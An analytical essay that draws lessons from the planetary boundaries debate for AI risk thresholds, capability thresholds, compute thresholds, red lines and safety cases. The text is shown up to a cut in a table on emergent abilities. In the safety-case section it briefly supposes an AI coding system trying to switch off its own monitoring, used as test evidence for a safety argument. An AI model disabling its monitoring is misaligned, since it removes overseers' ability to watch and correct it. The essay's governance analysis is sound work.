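# Lessons from the planetary boundaries debate for setting hard risk thresholds for AI

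## How planetary boundaries and AI risk thresholds are defined

The planetary boundaries framework is a set of limits on the pressure that people put on the Earth's climate, oceans, land and living things. Johan Rockström, an environmental scientist at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, and 28 co-authors proposed it in 2009. They identified nine processes that keep the planet in the state in which civilisation developed, and tried to set a numerical limit for each. They called the conditions within all nine limits the "safe operating space".

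AI policy now has similar limits. Companies that build the most capable systems have named levels of ability at which they will add safeguards or stop. The European Union attaches legal duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and campaigners want governments to ban some uses of AI outright. In both fields, people set limits some way short of a danger whose exact location nobody knows. People in both fields also often use the word "threshold", but they mostly mean different things by it.

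### The nine boundaries

In *Planetary Boundaries*, Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) took as their reference point the Holocene, the relatively stable period of roughly the last 10,000 years in which farming and complex societies developed. They argued that people have built so much on that stability that the Holocene's range of variation should define a desirable planet. For each process that could push the Earth out of that range, they looked for a control variable, a measurable quantity that tracks how far the process has moved. They then estimated a zone of uncertainty, the range of values that probably contains an abrupt change or a dangerous level, and set the boundary at the end where human pressure is lowest. For carbon dioxide, the zone ran from 350 to 550 parts per million, so they set the boundary at 350, when the concentration in the air was already about 387.

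Numbers could initially be set for only seven of the nine processes, not for chemical pollution or airborne particles. The original assessment was that humanity had crossed three boundaries: climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries*, a 2015 revision added land use to the crossed boundaries, and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research has published a yearly assessment since 2024. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) counted six crossings. Ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025.

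The newest edition, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), came out in September and again lists seven boundaries as breached. *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them* (Thompson, 2026) reports that all seven are at their worst recorded values. The assessment puts four in the high-risk zone and three in a milder zone of "increasing risk", according to *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026). The table compares the 2009 limits with the latest readings, which come from Globaia's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), an interactive companion to the assessment.

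| Process | Limit in 2009 (zone of uncertainty) | Reading in 2026 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 350 ppm CO2 (350–550); +1 watt per m² of extra heating (1.0–1.5) | 426 ppm; 3.1 watts per m² | Crossed, high risk |
| Biosphere integrity (in 2009, biodiversity loss) | 10 extinctions per million species a year (10–100) | 100 extinctions; people take 21% of plant growth | Crossed, high risk |
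| Nitrogen and phosphorus flows | 35 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, about 25% of natural fixation on land (25–35%); phosphorus reaching the sea at 10 times the natural rate (10–100 times) | 165 million tonnes of nitrogen; 18.2 million tonnes of phosphorus | Crossed, high risk |
| Novel entities (in 2009, chemical pollution) | None | No single figure | Crossed, high risk |
| Land-system change | 15% of ice-free land under crops (15–20%) | Forest fraction of 0.64 | Crossed, increasing risk |
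| Freshwater change | 4,000 km³ of water consumed a year (4,000–6,000) | 0.226 for rivers and lakes; 0.22 for soil moisture | Crossed, increasing risk |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation at 80% of its pre-industrial 3.44 (80–70%) | 2.85 | Crossed, increasing risk |
| Aerosol loading | None | 0.06 difference between the hemispheres | Within the limit |
| Stratospheric ozone | 5% below 290 Dobson units (5–10%) | 286 Dobson units | Within the limit |

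Several rows contain figures that are not directly comparable. Scientists have replaced some control variables. The land boundary used to count cropland and now counts forest, while the freshwater boundary used to count cubic kilometres and now counts the share of land where water flows or soil moisture have left their normal range. The ocean row uses the saturation state of aragonite, which expresses how easily corals and many molluscs can build with this form of calcium carbonate. A reading of 2.85 would have passed in 2009, when the limit was about 2.75 (80% of 3.44). Globaia's *Planetary Boundaries*, a dashboard that tracks the framework over time, carries a warning that each edition applies its own definitions, so a dial can move because the science has changed.

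Rockström and colleagues also calculated each boundary on the assumption that none of the others had been crossed, a condition that gets little attention. By their own count, that assumption was already false when they published, and with seven boundaries now crossed, it is false for all nine. If crossing one boundary narrows the safe range for another, as they thought it could, some of the published limits are too loose for current conditions.

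### System thresholds and chosen limits

The 2009 paper by Rockström and colleagues distinguishes thresholds from boundaries, a distinction that later writing often blurs. It defines a threshold as a non-linear transition in how a system works, such as the abrupt retreat of Arctic sea ice as warming exposes dark water that absorbs more heat. Thresholds are "intrinsic features" of the system. A tipping point is a threshold past which change feeds on itself and is hard or impossible to reverse. Boundaries are "human-determined values" of the control variable, set at a distance people consider safe. Choosing that distance "involves normative judgments".

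Ocean acidification shows the difference between a system threshold and a planetary boundary. Chemistry sets the threshold at a saturation state of 1, below which unprotected aragonite shells dissolve. The boundary is well above that, at 2.75, partly because many organisms suffer before their shells dissolve. Some build their shells 10 to 60% more slowly in the conditions that a doubling of carbon dioxide would bring. Polar water also falls below 1 long before the global average does. The choice of 2.75 depends on which organisms people want to protect and in which seas, and "Planetary Boundaries: Exploring the Safe Operating Space for Humanity" calls it a "subjective value".

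The original planetary boundaries framework sorted the boundaries into two types. The first type is meant to prevent crossing a known threshold at the scale of a continent or the whole planet. The main example is the climate boundary, which is tied to the loss of the great ice sheets. The second type covers slow processes for which nobody has evidence of a planetary threshold, such as land use, freshwater use and biodiversity loss. The framework still set limits for these processes, for two reasons. Local thresholds can add up to a global problem, as when fertiliser run-off flips many lakes from clear to murky. Steady losses can also bring another threshold closer, as when shrinking forests absorb less carbon. Critics have since argued that most of the nine boundaries belong to the second type.

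Ozone fits neither type neatly. The paper's summary table describes the ozone threshold as well established, and its textbook example of a threshold that humanity crossed without warning is the Antarctic ozone hole, the sharpest threshold in the paper. But the boundary applies to ozone outside the polar regions, where thinning would harm far more people, and the paper says that there is "no clear threshold" for that ozone.

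What it means to cross a boundary depends on its type. The zone of uncertainty shows where a cliff might lie if there is one, but otherwise it can only describe harm that gets gradually worse, which the newer label, "zone of increasing risk", suits better. Thompson recalls that Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 assessment, compared a crossed boundary to high blood pressure, which raises the odds of a heart attack without guaranteeing one. A November 2026 proposal for a tenth boundary, on the world's ice, snow and frozen ground, does not rely on any estimate of a cliff. According to the Globaia dashboard, the proposal sets the limits at the edge of the Holocene range (the 5th percentile for ice and snow) and calls them precautionary and provisional.

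A box in the 2009 paper lists four value judgments behind the boundaries:

1. People must decide what environmental change is unacceptable, since this determines which processes get a boundary at all.
2. They must decide how much risk to take: how near the zone of uncertainty to go, and how long to tolerate an overshoot.
3. The limit depends on how resilient the affected societies are, for example on whether coastal communities could cope with rising seas.
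4. Only dangers within an "ethical time horizon" count. It must be short enough to bear on decisions today and long enough to protect many generations.

The planetary boundaries paper refers to the risk that "the global community is willing to take". In practice, 29 scientists chose the cautious end of each zone of uncertainty on that community's behalf, without consulting it. They said the results were rough first estimates.

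### The vocabulary of AI limits

The AI terms are newer and less settled. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts the main ones by what they measure. "Frontier" AI here means the most capable general-purpose systems.

A risk threshold is a stated maximum for the probability and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. Other industries have used them for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues give an AI example with unspecified values, in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

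*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that there are no widely agreed criteria for when an AI risk passes from acceptable to intolerable. Existing numerical definitions tend to cover only the severity of a harm, not its probability. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, concerns risks that could "plausibly", rather than with a stated probability, contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company partial credit for this definition, but found no explicit link between it and the capability levels at which OpenAI promises to act.

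A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. For instance, a company might promise to tighten security once a model can give a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. Companies publish their thresholds and planned responses in policies called frontier safety frameworks. Developers use these thresholds in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. Capability thresholds are the most common way of deciding whether a risk from frontier AI is acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

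A model's capabilities are a proxy for the risk it poses. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because the harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well defended the targets are.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model's developer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* still cites that figure in October 2026. A US executive order used 10<sup>26</sup> until the government revoked it. Koessler and colleagues consider computation a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that is easy to measure and to forecast early in development. They would use it as a first filter to identify models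 that need closer examination, but never to decide whether a developer may release a model.

A red line is an AI behaviour, ability or use that its proponents want forbidden outright. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as unmanageable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that workshops held by an international campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, converged on six areas for red lines, including lethal autonomous weapons. The interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) used the term less strictly, to mean a point that triggers a large response from developers or governments. One participant complained that the more concrete such a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger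 that prompted it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear regulation formally introduced it in 1965, and industries that use it keep it up to date from early development to decommissioning, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For an AI system that writes code inside a company's network, a developer might argue that the system cannot switch off its monitoring, and cite tests in which it tried and failed. Jackson and colleagues point out that risk estimates belong in the evidence for a safety case, and that the case itself is not meant to estimate probabilities.

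A safety-case trigger is the event or test result that obliges a developer to produce a safety case. For example, if a model scores above an agreed level on a test of biological knowledge, the company must make the case before it releases the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes many frontier safety frameworks as working in roughly this order: a capability test, safeguards, then either a safety case or an analysis of the remaining risk.

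### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues connect the first two kinds of limit in three steps. First, a regulator or company sets a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm through people who might misuse it. Finally, they use the model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and analysts can use the same model to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

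In a hypothetical example, a regulator rules that no AI model may raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. In the risk model, 50 gangs attempt such an attack each year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, so the yearly risk without the AI model is about 5%. The regulator's limit allows each gang's chance of success to rise from 1.0 to about 1.2 in a thousand. The capability threshold is therefore the level of skill at which the AI model would raise a gang's chance of success by a fifth, and the developer has to find a test that detects this skill.

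Safeguards also affect this calculation. If they kept half the gangs from using the model, the other half could gain about 40% before the total exceeded the regulator's limit. But if there were 100 gangs and no safeguards, the permitted gain would drop to about 10%, even though the model had not changed. A capability threshold derived this way depends partly on criminals and their victims, so it goes out of date when they change.

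Jackson and colleagues compare two approaches to modelling AI risk. In the first, analysts build scenarios and estimate how often attacks begin, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows, first without AI and then with it. Experts translate scores on hacking tests into changes in those estimates, and a simulation uses the uncertainty in them to produce a range of yearly damages. The second approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that feed into it. It can include defences as well as attacks, but in its standard form it cannot represent feedback loops, such as attackers adapting to a new defence. Most current models also treat their parameters as independent, even though just ten parameters form 45 pairs that might be correlated. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified.

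Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform capability thresholds without dictating them, and that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. That seems sensible, provided somebody does use risk thresholds to inform the capability thresholds. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. Two years later, Jackson and colleagues still describe the published thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability. Most capability thresholds also lack the zone of uncertainty that the 2009 planetary boundaries paper gave for each limit, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell a cautious limit from a lax one.

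Koessler and colleagues also name value judgments, several of which match those of 2009. These include which harms are in scope, how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers, and what time horizon to use. Rockström and colleagues had many generations in mind, while Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might fit the business year, and admit that this would exclude a biological weapon that took several years to develop. Koessler and colleagues also weigh the benefits of the technology and the cost of making it safer, neither of which is among the four judgments of 2009. Existing practice offers little guidance on the right answer, because the yearly probability that regulators accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

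The baselines also differ. Planetary scientists measure change from a fixed point in the past. AI developers often count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they choose different baselines. If the baseline includes competitors' latest models, it rises with every release. Koessler and colleagues warn that this could lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

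### One word for two things

Under the 2009 definitions, what AI policy calls a "threshold" is usually a boundary. Legislators picked 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a power of ten, and nobody claims that a model changes its nature at that point. A capability threshold likewise marks the point at which a company has promised to act, whether or not the model or the world changes abruptly there. Writers on planetary boundaries also confuse the two terms. The Stockholm Resilience Centre, where the framework began, describes the boundaries as together marking "a critical threshold" for risks to societies.

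Confusing a system threshold with a chosen limit matters because the two need different support. Whether a system threshold exists, and where, is a question of evidence, while setting a limit also depends on how much risk people will accept. Showing that nothing abrupt happens at a limit therefore doesn't prove that the limit is in the wrong place, and a company's announcement of a capability threshold doesn't establish that an abrupt change occurs there.

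## The biodiversity boundary: does a global threshold exist?

The longest dispute over the planetary boundaries framework is about whether a planet-wide limit on biodiversity loss makes sense when nobody has found a system threshold to base it on.

In 2009 Rockström and colleagues set the biodiversity limit at 10 extinctions a year for every million species, about ten times the natural rate. If the Earth has 8 million species, that allows 80 extinctions a year. The actual rate was already at least ten times the limit, a bigger overshoot than for any other boundary. They called their number "a very preliminary estimate". Legal Planet's *How useful are "planetary boundaries"?* (2009) called it "a complete shot in the dark" and objected that they still presented it as a firm limit on human activity.

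Later editions kept the number but changed what it stands for. *Approaches to defining a planetary boundary for biodiversity* (Mace, Reyers and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the evidence and found weaknesses in the extinction rate, both as a metric and in its relevance to human needs. The 2015 revision renamed the boundary "biosphere integrity" and split it into genetic diversity, the inherited variation that lets life adapt, and functional diversity, the range of roles that organisms play in an ecosystem. Nobody could measure either for the whole planet, so as a stopgap the revision kept the extinction rate for genetic diversity and adopted a "biodiversity intactness index" for functional diversity. The index compares the average abundance of many species with their abundance in undisturbed habitat, and the revision set its limit at 90%.

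By 2025, the share of plant growth that people appropriate had replaced the index, with a limit of 10%. Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) puts the share at 30%, while Globaia gives 21% for 2026. People are very unlikely to have cut their use of plants by nearly a third in a year, so the method has almost certainly changed. The extinction rate, a stopgap measure, is still in use.

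### Whether the land biosphere could tip as a whole

In *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?* (2013), Brook, Ellis and colleagues asked what would have to be true for life on land to tip as a whole. They accept that lakes, forests and other local ecosystems have tipping points. They distinguish three ways an ecosystem can respond to pressure. The response can be proportional, or it can steepen sharply at some point because feedbacks amplify the change. It can also show hysteresis, where two stable states are possible at the same level of pressure, so easing the pressure may not bring back the old state. They count the last two patterns as tipping, and they define a planetary tipping point as either pattern appearing in a global total, such as the carbon stored in all land ecosystems.

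"Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?" (Brook et al., 2013) argues that a global tipping point is possible only if ecosystems everywhere face similar pressures and respond to them similarly, or if strong links between continents spread changes from one region to others.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 100 regions each flip to a new state at a different level of warming, and these levels are spread evenly between 1 and 5 degrees. Every extra tenth of a degree flips two or three more regions, so the global total changes smoothly even though each region changes abruptly. If all 100 flip at 3 degrees, the global total changes abruptly too. Links between regions could also make the global change abrupt. The flipping points are about 0.04 degrees apart, so if each flip puts more stress on the other regions than 0.04 degrees of warming would, the first flip sets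 off the second, and so on until all 100 have flipped. If each flip adds only half that much stress, about five regions flip per tenth of a degree, and the total still changes smoothly.

Brook and colleagues then look at four drivers of change and find that none meets the conditions:

- **Climate change.** Some models turn the Amazon into savanna at 3 to 4°C of warming, and northern forests may have a threshold at 3 to 5°C. But temperature and rainfall will change unevenly, and ecosystems respond differently. A shift in vegetation also alters the carbon dioxide in the air far less than burning fossil fuels does, so one region's collapse would add little to the pressure on the rest.
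- **Land use.** The effect of clearing land depends on what was there and what replaces it. Over the past half-century, total plant growth stayed fairly stable and land ecosystems kept absorbing carbon, while human land use reached its highest level in history.
- **Habitat fragmentation.** Local thresholds exist here, typically where 10 to 30% of the original habitat is left. They vary with the species and the surroundings, and the land between one species' fragments may be another's habitat.
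- **Loss of species.** Diversity helps ecosystems function mainly where species actually interact, which is locally. By one estimate, newly introduced plants outnumber the lost ones across about two-thirds of the land, even as the global count falls.

On the last point, they say that a global species count is a poor guide to how well the Earth system works, not that extinctions don't matter.

The argument is strong for fragmentation and species loss. It is weaker for climate, because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and the argument depends on local differences being large enough to blur the result. Brook and colleagues also consider each driver separately, although they mention in their glossary that habitat loss can make species more vulnerable to warming. They do find some links between distant regions. For example, farms in the western United States feed migrating snow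 geese, which have multiplied and damaged Arctic ecosystems.

Hughes, Carpenter, Rockström and colleagues (2013) took a different view in the same issue, in *Multiscale regime shifts and planetary boundaries*. They warn against confusing the speed of a change with the shape of the response to pressure. Suppose warming passes a forest's threshold today, but the trees take 300 years to die and give way to grass. The record would show a slow, smooth decline, even though the forest had already tipped. Ecosystems took millennia to finish responding to the end of the last ice age.

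That is a fair warning against treating a smooth record as proof that there is no threshold. But it doesn't answer Brook and colleagues' main argument, which concerns how the global total responds to pressure, however long the response takes. A slow response also makes thresholds harder to test for, since people could cross one centuries before the effects became obvious. Hughes and colleagues object more directly that trade and travel are tying ecosystems together. The Mediterranean has almost 1,000 introduced species and gains about 25 more each year. In the example of the 100 regions, people may be increasing the stress that each flip puts on the others. But Hughes and colleagues list how local shifts spread to larger scales as an open question, so they have identified a way the planet could tip but haven't shown that it is close to tipping.

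Lenton and Williams (2013), in *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points*, answered that the biosphere can tip, but not through the local dynamics of ecosystems, which affect one another only weakly. The rare global tipping points of the past arose from planet-wide interactions within the Earth system. Evolutionary innovations have also triggered global transformations, a process that standard tipping-point theory leaves out.

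This supports Lenton and Williams on the general question and Brook and colleagues on the biodiversity boundary. If the biosphere tips through planet-wide feedbacks or an evolutionary novelty, the number of extinctions per million species is a poor measure of how close it is to tipping. Lenton later told Rhett Butler, founder of the environmental news site Mongabay, that a tipping point makes it easier to set a safe boundary, but that not every boundary variable has one.

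### "Implausible science, pernicious policies"

The dispute resumed in 2017, when Montoya, Donohue and Pimm published *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*. The paper attacked both the science of the boundary, which its subtitle called "implausible", and the boundary's likely effect on policy, which it called "pernicious".

Montoya and colleagues asked why the rate of extinction should matter, rather than the number of species lost. After Polynesians settled Hawaii about 1,500 years ago, they wiped out so many species that even the global rate, averaged over a decade, would have been exceptional. That surely had local consequences, but Montoya and colleagues saw no reason why it should cause a collapse across the planet. They objected that nobody could reliably estimate the measures introduced in 2015 regionally or globally, and that the limits on them were arbitrary. They also cited a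 talk in which Rockström described the collapse of the Newfoundland cod fishery in 1989 as "a very precise tipping point". Catches had been about 300,000 tons a year until the late 1950s, then more than tripled in the 1960s before the stock fell steeply. Montoya and colleagues saw this as ordinary overfishing, which had happened in many places before.

On policy, they argued that a limit can make harm below it seem permissible. People who believe in a safe operating space may conclude that "growth within limits" is acceptable, and that they can carry on depleting the planet if it isn't visibly collapsing. They also gave an example of thresholds misdirecting conservation. To keep European forests from reaching a tipping point in timber production, advisers recommended thinning them and planting hardier species, which endangered old trees and the wildlife that depends on them.

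Rockström, Katherine Richardson and the Earth scientist Will Steffen replied that November in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework*. They wrote that a boundary is not a tipping point, that they had never claimed that biodiversity has a planetary tipping point, and that the framework assumes no global threshold for most of its processes. In their view, Montoya and colleagues had repeated the mistake of a 2012 report by the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank.

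The reply is right about the definition. The 2009 paper had put biodiversity among the slow processes with no evidence of a planetary threshold, and the 2015 revision explicitly distinguished boundaries from tipping points. But the critics' reading was understandable, because the 2009 paper also introduced all nine processes as "associated with dangerous thresholds". Ecologists who were not attacking the framework read it the same way. *Thresholds of biodiversity and ecosystem function in a forest ecosystem undergoing dieback*, for example, states that the concept "depends on the existence of ecological thresholds". The reply itself cited Hughes and colleagues' suggestion that there might be a planetary biodiversity tipping point.

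Montoya, Donohue and Pimm replied in 2018 with *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*. They noted that Rockström and his colleagues now compared a tipping point to a cliff and a boundary to a fence near it, an image they found entertaining but unhelpful. In their view, the group had replaced the extinction rate with a boundary that had an obscure meaning, undefined units and no explanation of how to measure it. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen published the final reply, *A doubly frustrating exchange*, that March. They pointed to a table in the 2015 revision that gives a control variable, a limit and a zone of uncertainty for each boundary.

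The rejoinder overstates its case. The 2015 revision did give units, even if the measures were stopgaps. Montoya and colleagues also wrote that land-use change was nowhere near its boundary in any version of the framework, although the 2015 revision had counted it as crossed. Still, the comparison with a fence exposes a gap. Without a cliff to show roughly where the fence should go, people need some other reason to put it at 10 extinctions per million species rather than 5 or 20. The 2009 definition offers one, a "dangerous level" of harm, but neither the online reply of November 2017 nor the final one of March 2018 explains what becomes dangerous at 10.

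Rockström and his co-authors made the stronger case on policy. Montoya and colleagues had praised the international Aichi targets, which included protecting 17% of land and 10% of the ocean. Rockström and his co-authors asked why people who would relax on reaching a planetary boundary wouldn't also relax on reaching 17%. They pointed out that countries had brought ozone back within its boundary and then kept to the rules. The world is so far over the biodiversity limit that getting back under it would take a transformation in how people manage land and sea, so it is hard to see how the limit could give anyone permission to do more damage.

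### A search for thresholds in 4,601 field results

If no abrupt change marks where a limit should be, data on how ecosystems respond to pressure might. In 2020 Helmut Hillebrand, an ecologist at the University of Oldenburg, and eight colleagues, including Montoya and Donohue, published the broadest attempt to find thresholds in such data. In *On using thresholds in addressing environmental change*, Hillebrand traces the idea for the study to conversations 20 years earlier about why gradual responses were so common in experiments when environmental policy relied on fixed thresholds.

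The team searched for meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of many others, on the effects of warming, fertiliser, land clearing, fishing and other pressures. From 979 search results they selected 24 meta-analyses and divided them into 36 datasets with 4,601 measured effects. These came from field experiments and field observations, not laboratories. Many of the experiments applied more pressure than ecosystems face today, which partly answers the objection that thresholds exist but have not been reached yet.

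Each effect is a log response ratio, the natural logarithm of an ecosystem measure under pressure divided by the same measure without that pressure. The ratio is zero if nothing changes, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if plants in a fertilised plot weigh twice as much as those in an untreated one.

A threshold should leave a pattern in such data. Under weak pressure no system has tipped, so responses stay close together. As the pressure rises, some systems tip and others don't, so responses spread out. They may even form two separate clusters, one for each state. The team ran three tests on every dataset:

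| Test | What it looks for | Datasets with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Responses that change with pressure, gradually or abruptly | 23 of 36 |
| Quantile ratio | Responses that are much more spread out at some pressures than at others | 8 of 36 |
| Hartigan's dip test | Responses that form two or more clusters | 0 of 36 |

The first test compares the distribution of responses *y* at each pressure *x* with the distribution at all pressures combined. It averages Σ P(*y*|*x*) log[P(*y*|*x*)/P(*y*)] over the pressures, and the result is zero only if pressure makes no difference. The second test takes the range that holds the middle 90% of responses at each pressure and divides its greatest width by its smallest. For each test, the team shuffled the pressures among the results 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a value as large.

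Even the eight positive results for spread were mostly unconvincing. In three of them the spread grew only at the highest pressure, and in two it shrank. That left three of the 36 datasets that fit a threshold: the effects of land use on mammal numbers, of warming on corals and of fertiliser on the respiration of microbes. When the team pooled all the data, the spread did increase, but only in the top 3.5% of the range of pressures. They called this a "sledgehammer effect", since a strong enough pressure will transform any system. Some responses exceeded a fivefold change even under the weakest pressures.

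Reviewers objected that a lack of evidence for thresholds is not evidence that none exist, so the team interpreted its results more cautiously. Reviewers also questioned how sensitive the tests were, and the team responded by simulating data in which it knew whether a threshold existed. It built nine scenarios, five with a threshold and four without, added random noise and ran the tests on 1,000 artificial datasets at each noise level. Without noise, the three tests together detected the threshold in four of the five scenarios that had one. The threshold in the fifth, which mixed abrupt and gradual responses, was harder to detect. With moderate noise, the test for clusters lost all its statistical power. The test for spread also weakened quickly, except in the unlikely case where every system tipped at the same pressure.

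It is not entirely clear how quickly detection became less reliable as noise increased. The team wrote in their main results that the test for spread was reliable only with nearly ideal data, but in their methods they described detection as highly reliable whenever the noise was less than half the size of the signal, at least for the first two tests. The first test also responds to gradual change, so a positive result from it doesn't indicate a threshold.

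The simulations make the study weak evidence that ecosystems lack thresholds, but much stronger evidence that nobody can locate them by pooling data from many places. Both results fit what Brook and colleagues had argued, since thresholds at different points blur into a smooth overall response. The study measured communities and ecosystems and didn't test for a planetary threshold. It also rarely followed them for longer than a few tens of generations, so it could have missed the slow shifts that concern Hughes and colleagues. Hillebrand and colleagues answered that nobody can test whether thresholds exist if people can always blame a missing one on too short a study.

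They drew the broad conclusion that "safe-operating spaces" probably can't be quantified. Four researchers, three of them at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, disputed this in the same journal in 2021. They argued that failing to find thresholds in pooled data doesn't overturn the extensive evidence of thresholds in particular ecosystems. They also argued that a safe operating space doesn't need a threshold. People can base it on the range of past variation, the services an ecosystem provides or expert judgment about acceptable change. The pooled data could even help by showing the pressure at which a typical response becomes unacceptable.

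Hillebrand and colleagues replied that they had never denied that thresholds exist. But studies that look for a threshold and find none are less likely to be published, so a list of positive cases doesn't show how common thresholds are. They also doubted that limits work as intended, warning that limits tend to become targets. Governments regularly allow fishing fleets to catch more than scientists advise, and when scientists give a range, governments choose quotas near the top of it. Farmers use pesticides at the highest permitted dose even where half as much would protect the crop equally well.

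The Stockholm group was right that a limit doesn't need a threshold, and its proposal to use the pooled data is the most practical idea in the exchange. The wide spread of responses makes the proposal harder to carry out, but not impossible. A limit that protected every ecosystem from a fivefold change would have to be close to zero, because some ecosystems change that much under the slightest pressure. A regulator could instead choose the pressure at which, say, one ecosystem in twenty loses half its plant growth. The data would show roughly where that point lies, but people would still have to decide whether one in twenty is acceptable.

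### What a limit does where nothing jumps

Montoya and colleagues feared that a limit would make people complacent about harm below it. But without a limit, gradual loss may never prompt anyone to act. Hughes and colleagues observe that people experience even rapid climate change as glacially slow, and suspect that there would be fewer sceptics if a century's warming arrived within a few years. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), a press release on the study, Hillebrand warns that small changes add up to a "shifting baseline", in which people gradually revise their idea of what a healthy ecosystem looks like. He was arguing against waiting for tipping points, but the same concern supports measuring a limit from a fixed baseline, so that many small losses eventually count as a breach.

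Both worries apply to AI capability thresholds. Whether dangerous abilities arrive in jumps is a separate question, but suppose danger rises smoothly with a model's skill. The hypothetical regulator from earlier lets an AI model add one percentage point to a yearly cyberattack risk of about 5%, so the model may raise each gang's chance of success by about a fifth. A model that raised that chance by 19% would add about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk, and one that raised it by 22% would add just over 1.0. The two models are almost equally dangerous, but the threshold would require only the second model's developer to act.

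If licensing is the main worry, the developer's duties should therefore increase gradually below the threshold. The company might restrict access a little at 10% and more at 15%, and report its test results throughout. It also shouldn't describe a model as safe just because it scored below the threshold. Otherwise it has a reason to stop just short of the threshold, or to choose tests that make the model score just below it, much as governments choose quotas near the top of the range.

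The worry about gradual loss is a reason to keep the threshold even though nothing changes abruptly there. Without one, each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, and no release is an obvious point to stop. A threshold with a moving baseline has nearly the same weakness. If the regulator compared each model with the level of risk after the previous release, five releases in a row could each add 0.9 percentage points, raising the yearly risk from about 5% to more than 9% without any developer breaking the rule. With a fixed baseline, the second release would break it.

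Licensing is probably a more serious problem for AI than for biodiversity. The world is already far beyond the extinction limit, so that limit currently permits very little. AI developers approach a capability threshold from below, and can treat everything short of it as allowed from the day they announce it. If companies published a zone of uncertainty for each threshold, the fishing quotas suggest that they would aim for the upper end. A company that publishes a range should therefore commit to acting at the lower end.

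## Do dangerous AI capabilities arrive in jumps?

The example of the two cyberattack models took for granted that danger rises smoothly with a model's skill. Brook and colleagues asked what would have to be true for life on land to tip as a whole, and the same question makes sense for AI. It helps to split it up first, because people who argue about sudden progress often have different relationships in mind:

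- from computation to ability: how much better a model performs as its developer spends more on training it
- from ability to accomplishment: how much more a person using the model, or an AI agent working alone, gets done
- from accomplishment to harm: how much more damage follows in the world

A system threshold could lie in any of them, and an abrupt change in one may not carry over to the next. For example, a chatbot could suddenly master laboratory theory without making amateurs any better at handling a pipette.

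### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3's score on a set of arithmetic problems stayed close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. If dangerous abilities appeared this abruptly, safety tests on one model would reveal little about what the next could do.

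Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the apparent sudden jumps came from how the tests were scored. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly showed up under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the improvement looked smooth.

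For example, suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and its mistakes are independent. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, it finishes the task with probability *p*<sup>20</sup>.

| Accuracy per step | Steps right, on average | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
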